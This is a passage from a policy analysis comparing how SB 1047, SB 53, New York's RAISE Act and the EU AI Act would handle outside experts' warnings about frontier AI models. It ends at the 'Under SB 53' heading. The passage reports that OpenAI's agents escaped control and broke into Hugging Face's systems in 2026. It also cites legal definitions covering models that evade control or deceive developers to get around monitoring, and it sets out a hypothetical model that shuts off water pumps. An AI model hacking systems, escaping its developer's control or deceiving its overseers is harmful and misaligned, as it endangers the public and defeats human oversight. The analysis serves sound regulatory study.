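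At a price of one dollar for 10^18 operations, a run of 10^26 operations is exactly at both thresholds. If the price halves, that run costs $50 million and is no longer covered. Only runs above 2 × 10^26 operations then pass the cost test, so lowering the compute threshold T to 10^25 would not cover any more models. Computing has tended to become cheaper over time, so the board's most important vote could have had no practical effect when the agency wanted to widen the law. The vote would still have mattered for proposals to narrow the law, because a high enough T would exclude models that pass the cost test.

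The sponsors had defended a fixed dollar threshold of this kind for fine-tuning. Calvin stressed that anyone who spent less than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model would never count as its developer, and that no agency could change this. The fixed thresholds gave small companies certainty, but they would also have kept the board's experts from helping to extend the law to a cheap model that turned out to be dangerous.

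### What the board would not have known

Under the bill, nearly all information about particular models went to the Attorney General. Developers had to report safety incidents to that office within 72 hours, send it yearly statements of compliance, and give it their full safety protocols and audit reports on request. Employees could take concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner. The Attorney General could pass an employee's complaint to the Governor or publish it, but the bill did not mention sending it to the board.

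Board members would normally have seen only the redacted protocols and audit reports that developers had to publish. The weapons expert might have voted on guidance about biological risks without seeing the test results that revealed them. The bill gave the board no equivalent of the EU panel's route for requesting a company's documents, perhaps because a body that only approves general rules needs them less. Still, members would have struggled to judge whether the guidance worked without knowing how models had failed.

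### Who would have decided about a particular model

The developer would have made the first decisions. Before training, it would have had to put cybersecurity protections in place, be able to shut the model down, and write a safety and security protocol describing how it would test for dangers. Before releasing the model, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep records of the tests, and take reasonable care to add suitable safeguards. A cyberattack on critical infrastructure, for example, would have counted as a critical harm if it did at least $500 million of damage.

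The bill banned releasing a model if the risk was unreasonable, but the developer did not need anyone else to agree that the risk was reasonable. The developer's first statement of compliance for a model was due within 30 days after release, so the Attorney General might have received it when many people were already using the model.

Earlier versions had required a protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" of safety. In August, lawmakers changed this to a duty of reasonable care, a familiar standard in American law based on what a reasonable person would have done in the same situation. To decide whether a developer had met this standard, a court could consider the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks. The court could also compare the protocol with those of companies with similarly powerful models.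 That comparison would have helped expose a single careless company, but would have been less useful if the whole industry had weak protocols.

The outside auditor would have had access to unredacted material and would have had to report any violations and recommend improvements. But the auditor could not have blocked a release, and a developer could have launched a model months before the next audit. Anthropic noted in a letter to Newsom on 21 August that developers would have to undergo the audit but would not have to follow the recommendations. Ignoring a recommendation would still have been risky, because the Attorney General could have obtained the report and shown it to a court.

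The Attorney General would have decided whether to sue, and a court would have had the final say. A judge could have ordered a developer to withdraw a model even if the developer's auditor had found no fault with it. The board might have affected such a case indirectly, through guidance it had approved earlier. Developers would have had to consider that guidance, and a court would probably have been suspicious of a developer that ignored it without a good reason.

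### Penalties, and suing before anyone is hurt

The maximum civil penalty for a first violation was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations. A developer that had spent $200 million on computing could have faced a penalty of up to $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one. Courts could also have awarded damages, including punitive damages, so the total after a disaster might have been far higher. For auditors and operators of large computing clusters, penalties started at a maximum of $50,000 and could reach $10 million for a group of related violations.

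The August amendments limited penalties on developers to violations that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed "an imminent risk or threat to public safety". It is unclear whether "imminent" also applies to "threat". If it doesn't, the Attorney General could have sought penalties over a more distant threat to public safety, much earlier than the sponsors suggested.

The amendments had the opposite effect on injunctions, which are court orders to do something or stop doing it. Under the July text, a court could order a developer to change or shut down a model only if it had caused harm or posed an imminent risk, but the court could impose penalties without meeting that condition. The final text applied the condition to penalties and removed it from injunctions.

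If a developer had released a covered model in 2026 without writing a safety protocol, and nothing had yet gone wrong, the July text would have let the Attorney General seek a penalty but probably not an injunction. Under the final text, the Attorney General probably could not have sought a penalty but could have asked a court to order the developer to comply. Calvin argued that California law already restricts injunctions to acts that threaten irreparable injury, so a judge would not have granted one lightly. Anthropic still considered the power "a vector for overreach".

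The final version was better suited to preventing disasters, because an injunction can stop a dangerous release, while a fine for missing paperwork may cost a rich company very little. But that version also relied more on the Attorney General's judgement, and the bill no longer gave that office a team of specialists to advise it.

### Objections to the division and the board

In a letter to the Assembly on 23 July, Anthropic (2024) refused to support the bill unless lawmakers made substantial changes, including abolishing the Frontier Model Division. It argued that the division had a broad but vague mandate in a field without established best practices, and lacked experience of building frontier models. It warned that the division might be wrong about what prevents disasters or follow a political agenda, and that its mistakes could hurt start-ups and independent developers.

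Anthropic wanted developers to write and publish their own safety protocols, with the state mostly enforcing honesty about them. If a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability. This approach would let companies change their methods as the science improved, but it would work less well on a company that didn't believe in the risk or could never pay for the damage.

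Anthropic did not mention the board in its letter, but it asked lawmakers to delete the whole section that created the division. This would also have eliminated the board, which was in the same section. Anthropic proposed giving the Government Operations Agency only the power to raise the threshold so that the law covered fewer models.

Lawmakers made some of the changes Anthropic wanted. They abolished the division and narrowed the penalties, but kept the board and let the agency move the compute threshold in both directions. In its August letter, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It still worried that the agency's binding rules for auditors could distract from safety if handled badly. It again did not mention the board, which could have rejected those rules.

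Most seats on the nine-member board were for specialists, which partly addressed the complaint about expertise. The board did less to address the lack of hands-on experience, because the ban on financial interests would have excluded nearly everyone building frontier models at the time, leaving mainly academics and former employees of the leading companies.

Meta made a broader complaint in a letter quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory (2024). Its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, wrote that the bill would endanger open-source models and "rely on standards that do not exist". Sherman had a point about timing, because audits and penalties would have begun on 1 January 2026, a year before the state's own guidance was due.

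The California Chamber of Commerce argued that developers would avoid releasing open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, if they needed a way to shut them down and could be liable for what strangers did with them. The Assembly committee responded by limiting the shutdown duty to copies that the developer controls. The sponsors pointed to the $10 million limit for fine-tuning, and the open-source community had a seat on the board from the start. The committee's change dealt with the shutdown problem, but some of the worry about liability was still reasonable. Developers would have had to test for risks from later modifications, and a court might have decided that releasing an easily modified model was careless in itself.

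The board already existed in July as the division's supervisor, and it did not inherit the division's staff work, such as reviewing certifications. From the New World, a publication hostile to the bill, was therefore wrong to claim that lawmakers had merely renamed the division as the board. The critics were right that some of the division's powers survived, though these had moved to the agency.

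Some opposition came from outside industry. On 19 August, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that the amendments had improved the bill, but saw "substantial problems" in its basic design. Wiener believed the amendments addressed "the core concerns expressed by Anthropic and many others in the industry" (Zeff, 2024, *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*). In his office's press release, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, he called the bill a "light touch" measure that turned the largest companies' voluntary promises into law. That was a fair description of the safety protocols, which several companies already had, but less so of the compulsory audits and the Attorney General's power to sue.

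### What Newsom objected to

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) mentions the board once, as a state entity that would "oversee the development of these models", and contains no objection to it.

That description is inaccurate because the board only approved rules. The Senate Judiciary Committee had used almost the same words in April, when the bill proposed the division instead of the board. Newsom's office may have reused an old summary. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection repeated the mistake in its 2025 analysis of SB 53.

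Newsom's main objection was that the bill used cost and computing power to decide which models to regulate. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so a law aimed only at the largest ones could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it imposed strict standards on even basic uses of a large model. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing, and a framework that could keep pace with the technology.

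Newsom's point about smaller models was a good one, since the cost test would have excluded any model that was cheap to train, however dangerous. But it is an argument for giving experts more power than the bill did. A board that could flag individual models, whatever their training cost, would have met his concern better than one that voted on thresholds.

His point about settings is weaker for general-purpose models. If a model deployed to answer questions about recipes can also explain how to make a pathogen, the harmless setting doesn't remove the danger. The bill's duties also covered critical harms, so they required much less of ordinary uses than the message suggests.

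Newsom's veto message did not discuss the yearly updates to the thresholds, audit rules and guidance, which were the bill's main way of keeping pace with the technology. The bill required the agency to base the thresholds on technological developments and scientific literature. The message did not argue that yearly updates were too slow, or that a new board would make them slower, so it is poor evidence that he opposed expert boards.

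Newsom agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and that a state law might be justified if Congress did nothing. Wiener called the veto "a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations", as quoted in TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*. Newsom announced that experts including Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, would help the state develop "workable guardrails". Exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, which kept SB 1047's plan for a public computing cluster, according to the Office of the Governor of California (2025), but did not bring back the board.

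## What do SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have in place of a board?

Under SB 53, developers assess their own models and disclose the results, and two state offices receive reports of incidents and lawbreaking. The law also protects some employees who raise objections. It gives outside experts no vote and no right to a response. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) puts similar duties on developers and creates an office within the state's financial regulator.

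### What the 2025 expert report recommended

The working group that Newsom set up after his veto released a draft in March 2025 and a final 53-page report in June, according to the Transparency Coalition's *Complete guide to the California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Lawmakers drew heavily on the advice of Bommasani and colleagues when they wrote SB 53, though the report did not argue for or against any particular bill.

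The group wanted developers to disclose more about how they acquire data, keep models safe and secure, test them before release and track their effects afterwards. The transparency scores behind this advice included 31% for risk mitigation and 15% for downstream impacts, according to Mondaq's *California releases comprehensive report for AI governance*.

The group also wanted outsiders to check what companies disclosed. Researchers who probe a model for dangers may break the company's terms of use, and the company could then close their accounts or sue them. The group therefore recommended a "safe harbor" that would legally protect people who evaluate models in good faith.

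It suggested an incident reporting system like those in healthcare and transport, with mandatory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. The National Law Review's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* (2025) quotes the group as saying that such a system "does not necessarily require AI-specific regulatory authority or tools". The group also suggested that whistleblower protection might extend beyond reports of lawbreaking to cover, for instance, reports that a company has failed to follow its own safety policy.

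The group's idea of verification resembled software security, where many unconnected researchers look for flaws. The group did not propose a board or any other standing body to review developers' claims. A hundred testers will try more things than a nine-member board would, but a tester who finds something alarming can only publish it or tell someone, and nobody has to reply.

Senator Wiener cited the group's recommendations when he expanded SB 53 in July 2025 (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). The final law covers disclosure, incident reports and whistleblowers. It omits the safe harbor, the recommendation that would have helped outside experts most.

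### What developers must disclose

Most of SB 53 concerns "catastrophic risk". In the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, this is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done at least one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
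- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

Developers have four main duties to disclose information.

| Document | Who must produce it | When | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | Review at least once a year | The public |
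| Transparency report | All frontier developers, with risk assessments from large ones | Before or at the release of a new model | The public |
| Summary of risks from using models internally | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Office of Emergency Services |
| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery | Office of Emergency Services |

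The safety framework is the most important of these documents. It must describe how the company decides whether a model is dangerous, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risk that a model will get around oversight inside the company. The company must follow its framework.

SB 53 sets no minimum standard for the framework's content. A company could set its danger threshold so high that no model would reach it, and still comply if it published the threshold and kept to it. The company can also loosen the framework at any time, and then has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. Precise promises carry more legal risk than vague ones, so the law discourages companies from being precise.

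Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must normally describe what they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years, but SB 53 assigns no one to check the redactions.

The 24-hour report required in an emergency goes to an appropriate authority, which could be the police and not the Office of Emergency Services.

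### Nobody outside the company has to check its claims

Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services reviews developers' incident reports, but it does not have to reach a conclusion or reply, and the law does not empower it to question the company, test the model or order a change. The law does not expressly require the Office to read the summaries of internal risks. The Office must restrict these summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and the clause that lets it pass incident reports to the Governor, the Legislature and other agencies does not mention the summaries.

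A large developer could lawfully disclose that it used no outside evaluators in its assessments. Americans for Responsible Innovation complains in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has "no systematic way to verify compliance" and leaves enforcement to news reports, tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. The group also quotes Newsom as saying the law "does a little, not enough".

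Companies risk a penalty for lying. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers must not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. But the ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that sincerely underestimates a danger, using methods most of the industry shares, has probably not broken the law, though a second team of experts might catch the mistake.

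The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. That is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold for large developers, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. The penalty clause covers only large developers, although smaller ones also have to publish transparency reports and report incidents.

The best argument for this design is that nobody knew enough in 2025 to write good safety standards. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, argues that a law that generates evidence is a sensible first step, because acting too early could lock in bad policies and acting too late could leave the public exposed.

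That is a good reason not to write detailed standards, but a weaker reason to leave out expert reviewers. A panel would also have generated evidence by commenting on the frameworks, without setting any standard. The Carnegie report concludes that California needs a stronger system of evaluation and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. One of its authors, Michael Chen, has since moved to the Office of Emergency Services, so the Office has at least some specialist knowledge.

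### Two provisions that look a little like a board

By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend to the Legislature whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It must consider federal and international thresholds, as well as input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies. It must favour definitions that are simple, that companies can apply before training begins, and that outsiders can verify.

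SB 1047 would have required the board's approval to update the compute threshold. Under SB 53, the Department instead advises the Legislature on updates. Experts can send the Department comments, but neither they nor the Department can block anything. If the Legislature ignores the advice, the threshold stays at 10^26 operations.

The Department's task also does not cover the definitions of "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident", which determine what companies must assess and report. The definition of "critical safety incident" was the one that needed attention in 2026.

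The other provision creates a 14-member consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research. Four members are experts in technology and AI, four come from universities and national laboratories, three from labour organisations, and three from groups such as ethicists and consumer advocates. On paper, the consortium is larger and more varied than SB 1047's board.

The consortium must work out what the CalCompute cluster would cost, who could use it and who would run it. It has no role in reviewing companies' models. Its work depends on the state budgeting money for it, and it dissolves once it has sent its report to the Legislature, due by 1 January 2027. CalCompute might eventually help academics study large models independently, but they would still have no official way to make the state respond to their findings.

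### An employee can object, but an outside expert cannot

The whistleblower rules are the only formal channel in SB 53 for an expert who thinks a developer is doing something dangerous. Members of the public can report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, but only after it has happened. The Office "may" review these reports, but it must review those from developers.

The special protection covers employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". This presumably includes people who test models for dangerous capabilities or run the company's incident response. It probably excludes an engineer on another team who notices a problem. Earlier versions of the bill also covered contractors, but lawmakers removed that coverage, according to the California Legislature's list of late amendments. People at outside evaluation companies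 therefore don't qualify, though they may know a model's dangers better than most of the developer's staff.

A protected employee can report to any of these:

- the Attorney General
- a federal authority
- a manager with authority over the employee
- another covered employee who has the authority to investigate or fix the problem

The list omits the Office of Emergency Services, which is odd because companies send their own incident reports there. It also omits journalists and the public, so these rules would not protect an open letter like the one from OpenAI staff in 2024.

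The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53, or that a catastrophic risk from its work puts the public in "specific and substantial danger". The second ground matters because releasing a dangerous model may not break any rule. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly covers violations of law. An ordinary engineer who thought a model was dangerous but legal would therefore have weaker protection than a safety specialist who thought the same.

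SB 53's whistleblower rules cover any broadly capable model that a frontier developer makes, including models below the compute threshold. In this respect they are broader than the rest of the law.

Large developers must also give employees a way to report concerns anonymously inside the company. A good-faith belief is enough to make a report. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any officer or director accused in a report.

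This is the only provision in SB 53 that requires anyone to answer an expert's warning, and it places that duty on the company. The company can answer that it looked into the concern and disagrees. An employee who then goes to the Attorney General has no right to a reply. The Attorney General only has to publish an anonymised yearly summary for the Legislature and the Governor, starting in January 2027.

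The protection against retaliation is fairly strong. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal or other punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way anyway. A court can order the company to stop the retaliation during the case, and can make it pay a successful employee's legal fees.

Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that the late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. "Illusion" seems too harsh a word for the safety staff the law covers, who gain real legal help, but the criticism is fair for everyone else. The whistleblower channel also depends on people whose careers and shares may be tied to the company, so it does little about the conflict of interest that led lawmakers to look for outside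 experts.

### The audit that lawmakers dropped

For two months in 2025, SB 53 included a provision that would have required developers to have a third party audit them every year. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added it in July, with a 2030 start date to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow.

The *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) explains that lawmakers removed it before the final votes in September to reduce opposition to the bill. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made companies' assessments of internal risks confidential.

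The auditors would have checked whether a developer followed its own protocols but not whether those protocols were good enough, so a company with a weak protocol could have passed. The audit was much closer to financial auditing than to a scientific panel, and it would have started more than four years after the law was signed. It would still have addressed the problem that Americans for Responsible Innovation raised, because someone outside the company would have regularly compared its promises with its conduct.

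### SB 53's first year

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, but there appears to be no public count of the incident reports filed since then. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to start publishing anonymised yearly summaries until 1 January 2027.

The first big test came in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face. The state's position was that the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting, as Pho (2026) described in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The definition of a critical safety incident makes this easy to understand. It covers four kinds of event:

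1. unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or modification, that results in death or bodily injury
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
3. loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
4. a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

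OpenAI had lost control of its agents, but nobody was physically hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth category comes closest because it requires no injury, but it applies only if the agents deceived OpenAI. An agent can escape through a flaw in a test environment without deceiving anyone.

The deadline would have had a weakness too, because the 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that monitors its agents badly gets more time to report. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

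In August, OpenAI asked California for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards", Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the earlier SB 1047, told Pho that Newsom should have signed the earlier bill. SB 1047 would have required yearly audits from 2026, but its board would have had no role in investigating the attack.

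California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and then subpoenaed OpenAI (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). In mid-November he sued the company, accusing it of misleading and endangering the public by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and of stonewalling state investigations (Johnson 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

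The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. One likely reason is that Bonta wants a court to order changes at OpenAI. SB 53 provides for penalties, but the only court orders it mentions protect whistleblowers. A breach of SB 53 could still be relevant to such a case, because the unfair competition law also covers business practices that other laws prohibit.

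The lawsuit shows that California can act against a developer without an expert board. But Bonta's office acted after an attack that the victim had discovered and the press had covered.

### Plans to bring outside experts back

In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing. SB 813 lets the state certify "independent verification organizations", which assess AI models for risks. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Neither law requires developers to undergo an audit (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). Under SB 813, an audit is relevant to a later lawsuit against the company over harm, but does not decide it.

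Newsom then issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026) on 18 September, asking the Government Operations Agency how to go further. The order asked about placing verification organisations inside the large developers' labs, having them check the documents SB 53 requires, and adding a "kill switch" for frontier models. It also asked for a wider definition of critical safety incidents that would cover the summer's loss-of-control incidents.

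The agency's recommendations, released on 18 November, would be a large change from SB 53. The state would set baseline safety standards, and companies would need independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and could limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), four experts advised the agency: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich.

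In both 2024 and 2026, after a political shock, California asked a group of experts what the law should be. Neither group had a standing right to warn the state about a particular model. The new recommendations rely on certified verification organisations for outside scrutiny. These organisations would see far more of a company's work than the EU panel does, but their independence would depend heavily on who chose and paid them.

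These are still proposals. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after he takes office in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). Lawmakers introduced several bills on 7 December, including AB 1, which would build on SB 53. Mowshowitz supports AB 1 as bringing the law "closer to what it should have been in the first place" (*RTFB*, 2026). Another of the new proposals would station independent safety auditors inside the leading developers (PYMNTS, *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs*, 2026). California bills normally take effect the following January, so a law passed in 2027 would usually apply from 2028. Moses notes that lawmakers can speed this up with an urgency clause, which needs a two-thirds vote.

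### Could federal law replace SB 53?

SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. The Office of Emergency Services can let companies follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of California's if the federal rule is at least roughly as strict.

In June 2026, OpenAI proposed that Congress write SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 into federal law and then bar states from adding their own rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls this "reverse federalism". The proposal came in the same week as a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have extended California's disclosure duties nationwide but could also have prevented California from adding the outside verification it now wants.

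Congress had not passed such a law by 18 September, when Newsom complained of federal inaction in his order. States also face pressure in the courts, since a Justice Department task force is targeting California's AI laws, among others, according to Moses. A binding safety standard or a body that could block releases would probably be a more tempting target than a duty to publish documents.

### New York's office in the Department of Financial Services

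Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with lawmakers on amendments that brought it close to SB 53. Large developers must publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents within 72 hours of determining that they occurred, compared with 15 days in California. These duties begin on 1 January 2027, so the Act has no enforcement record yet.

The amended Act also creates an office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The office will assess large developers and publish a report every year. It can write regulations under the Act, and developers have to file disclosure statements with it and help fund it. The Attorney General, rather than the office, takes companies to court over missing reports or false statements, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

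Unlike California, New York therefore has a public body whose main job is to follow these companies. Its staff can compare several developers' protocols and notice when one falls behind. The office can also write rules, so it may be able to fix some gaps without waiting for the Legislature.

But the office is a regulator, closer to the EU's AI Office than to its scientific panel. Its staff are state officials, and the Act doesn't reserve any role for independent scientists or let them demand a decision about a model. The office also cannot stop a release. Outside experts can comment on regulations it proposes, as anyone in New York can, but those comments are about general rules rather than a particular model.

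## What would happen to the same warning under each law?

In this invented example, a developer with annual revenue of $2 billion starts selling a new general-purpose AI model in the EU and California on 11 January 2027. The training run took 3 × 10^26 operations and cost $300 million, so the model is above the thresholds in all three laws. The developer runs every copy on its own servers, and customers use the model over the internet.

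Three independent experts finish testing the model on 22 February, six weeks after it went on sale. They built a replica of a water company's control network and told the model to shut off the pumps. It succeeded in seven of ten attempts, with no human help after the first instruction. The developer had concluded in its published assessment that the model could not complete such an attack without a skilled operator. When the experts send the developer their results, it replies that a real water company would have security staff watching for intruders, and it keeps selling the model.

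The developer's objection has some merit, because defenders do catch intruders and ten attempts on one replica is a small experiment. But seven successes make it hard to claim that the model cannot do this at all.

### In the EU, if the three sit on the scientific panel

The experts could start preparing an alert the same day. They would rely on the concrete-risk ground, since nobody disputes that the model is in the systemic-risk class. If water companies in several member states use similar control software, the risk is probably wide enough to count as a Union-level risk.

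They would need the votes of 28 colleagues to reach the 31 required for an alert. If they wanted to see the developer's own test records first, they would need 17 colleagues to reach the 20 votes required for a request for assistance, and the Commission would have to appoint one of them as rapporteur. In the table below, only the AI Office's two-week limits come from the European Commission's implementing regulation. The other times are guesses, and fairly optimistic for a part-time panel.

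| Step | Alert at once | Documents first |
|---|---|---|
| Commission appoints a rapporteur | – | 1 week |
| 20 members authorise the request | – | 1 week |
| AI Office decides on the request | – | 2 weeks |
| Developer answers | – | 3 weeks |
| Experts draft the alert | 1 week | 1 week |
| 31 members vote for it | 1 week | 1 week |
| AI Office decides on the alert | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Total | 4 weeks | 11 weeks |

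The direct route would produce a decision by 22 March, ten weeks after the model went on sale. The other route would take until 10 May, or 17 weeks after. On either route, the AI Office could restart its two-week period by asking a question.

The developer's records might show why its tests missed the attack. For instance, the model may have had fewer tools or less time. But the AI Office can ask for those records once it has the alert, so the experts should wait for them only if too few colleagues found ten attempts convincing.

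The three could also informally suggest questions for the developer, as the European Commission says the panel did in autumn 2026. This could be quicker than a vote, but the AI Office would have no deadline.

### After the AI Office's decision

If the AI Office closed the alert on 22 March, the model would stay on sale and the panel might not learn the office's reasons. If the office pursued the alert, it would probably start by requesting the developer's test records.

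After that, no fixed time limit applies. The Commission sets the deadline for the developer's answer, and under its 2026 regulation on evaluations and fines it can extend the deadline if the developer gives good reasons.

The AI Office could also evaluate the model without waiting for a designation, because the model is already classed as posing systemic risk. It could repeat the experiment on a replica with security staff on duty, which would address the developer's objection. Neither Californian law gives a public body an express power to demand access to a model for such a test.

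Sales would continue throughout, because neither an alert nor an evaluation suspends them. The Commission could request a restriction or recall, but the developer would normally have ten working days to comment first. Even if the Commission moved straight from the alert to a restriction, the model would probably stay on sale into April. That would be very fast for a decision based on one disputed experiment. More likely, the model would stay on sale for months while the Commission evaluated it.

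Interim measures could take the model off the market sooner, but the Commission would need evidence of an infringement as well as an urgent risk. A mistaken risk assessment might not be enough to show an infringement. A developer that had given the model realistic tools and plenty of time, and had still seen it fail, could argue that it had assessed the risk properly even though its conclusion later proved wrong. A developer that had run only a few quick tests would have a much weaker case.

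The order of the Commission's steps would also matter, because its regulation provides for interim measures "before opening proceedings" that may lead to a fine. Read literally, the regulation could prevent the Commission from ordering interim measures once it has opened those proceedings. This may be a drafting accident, but the developer's lawyers could still rely on it.

If the Commission closed proceedings because the developer's answers reassured it, it could reopen them after finding that the answers were incorrect or misleading. It could also reopen them if the model's systemic risks changed significantly.

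### In the EU, if the three are not on the panel

Outsiders cannot start an alert, so their simplest option would be to send the results to a panel member, who would have no duty to reply. An interested member could begin drafting an alert, but would need 30 others to vote for it. Panel members would probably also want to repeat the experiment, since none of them had run it, and that could add weeks.

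None of the three complaint channels the AI Office has opened fits this case well. Anyone can use the general complaint tool described in CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations*, but the tool covers AI systems that the AI Office supervises. The experts could use it to complain about a chatbot the developer had built on its model, but their objection is to the assessment of the model itself.

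The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) also lets companies that build products on somebody else's model allege a breach of Articles 53 to 55 of the Act, which include the duty to assess systemic risks. If one of the three experts ran a small software firm whose product used the model, the firm could complain about this assessment, but the other two experts could not, although they know just as much about the danger.

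The third channel accepts anonymous reports from people "professionally connected" to model providers, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. That might include a contractor who had tested the model for the developer, but it probably wouldn't include three people whose only connection is that they tested the product and found a problem.

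If the experts were not on the panel, they could still send the same results to the AI Office or publish them. The Office might well act on its own initiative if the results looked serious, but no two-week limit would apply. The model would stay on sale unless the Commission chose to intervene.

### Under SB 1047

If Newsom had signed SB 1047, the Board of Frontier Models could not have acted on this model in February 2027. The Government Operations Agency's first rules would have been due on 1 January, ten days before the release, and the next set a year later. The agency might then have proposed guidance that developers should test their models on replicas of real networks, and the board could have approved it ten months after the warning.

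Seats on the board would not have helped the three experts much. They would have held three of the nine votes and would probably have needed two more to pass the new guidance or block a weak version. They could not have put their test results to a vote. The new guidance could still have affected this model if it remained on sale, because the bill required developers to reconsider their safeguards every year.

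The experts would have done better to contact the developer's auditor, who could have compared their results with the developer's unredacted records. An auditor who knew of the results and still reported that everything was in order might have broken the bill's rule against knowing misrepresentation.

But the next yearly audit could have been many months away, and the bill gave outsiders no right to be heard by the auditor. Even a very critical audit report would not have taken the model off the market.

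That leaves the Attorney General, who should already have had the developer's statement of compliance by the time the experts wrote. Under the California Legislature's final text, the statement would have been due on 10 February, signed by a senior executive and setting out the harms the model might cause. The Attorney General could have checked it against the experts' results.

The developer also had to record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. The bill did not expressly give the Attorney General access to those records on request, but a court case could have forced the developer to disclose them. An outside team could then have repeated the tests and perhaps found out why they missed the attack. The Attorney General had no specialist staff for this, so the three experts might have become witnesses.

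The developer might not have had to report the experts' findings as a safety incident, because the bill's incident list did not clearly cover the discovery of a previously unknown ability. If the developer had trained the model to refuse such requests and the experts had got around the refusals, that might have counted as a critical failure of its technical controls. But in this example the developer thought the model was incapable of the attack, so it may have had no relevant safeguard to fail.

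To win, the Attorney General would have had to persuade a court that the risk was unreasonable and the possible harm large enough. Cutting off one town's water for an afternoon would probably not have caused mass casualties or $500 million of damage, but a model that could do the same to dozens of water companies might have. The developer could have answered that its tests were as good as its competitors'.

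The model would have stayed on sale until a court ordered otherwise. California courts can grant temporary orders within days in urgent cases, so a confident Attorney General could have acted faster than the EU's ordinary procedure allows. The developer could have obeyed such an order quickly, because the bill required developers to be able to shut down the copies they controlled. But the bill did not require the Attorney General to sue, respond to the experts or decide by a deadline.

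### Under SB 53

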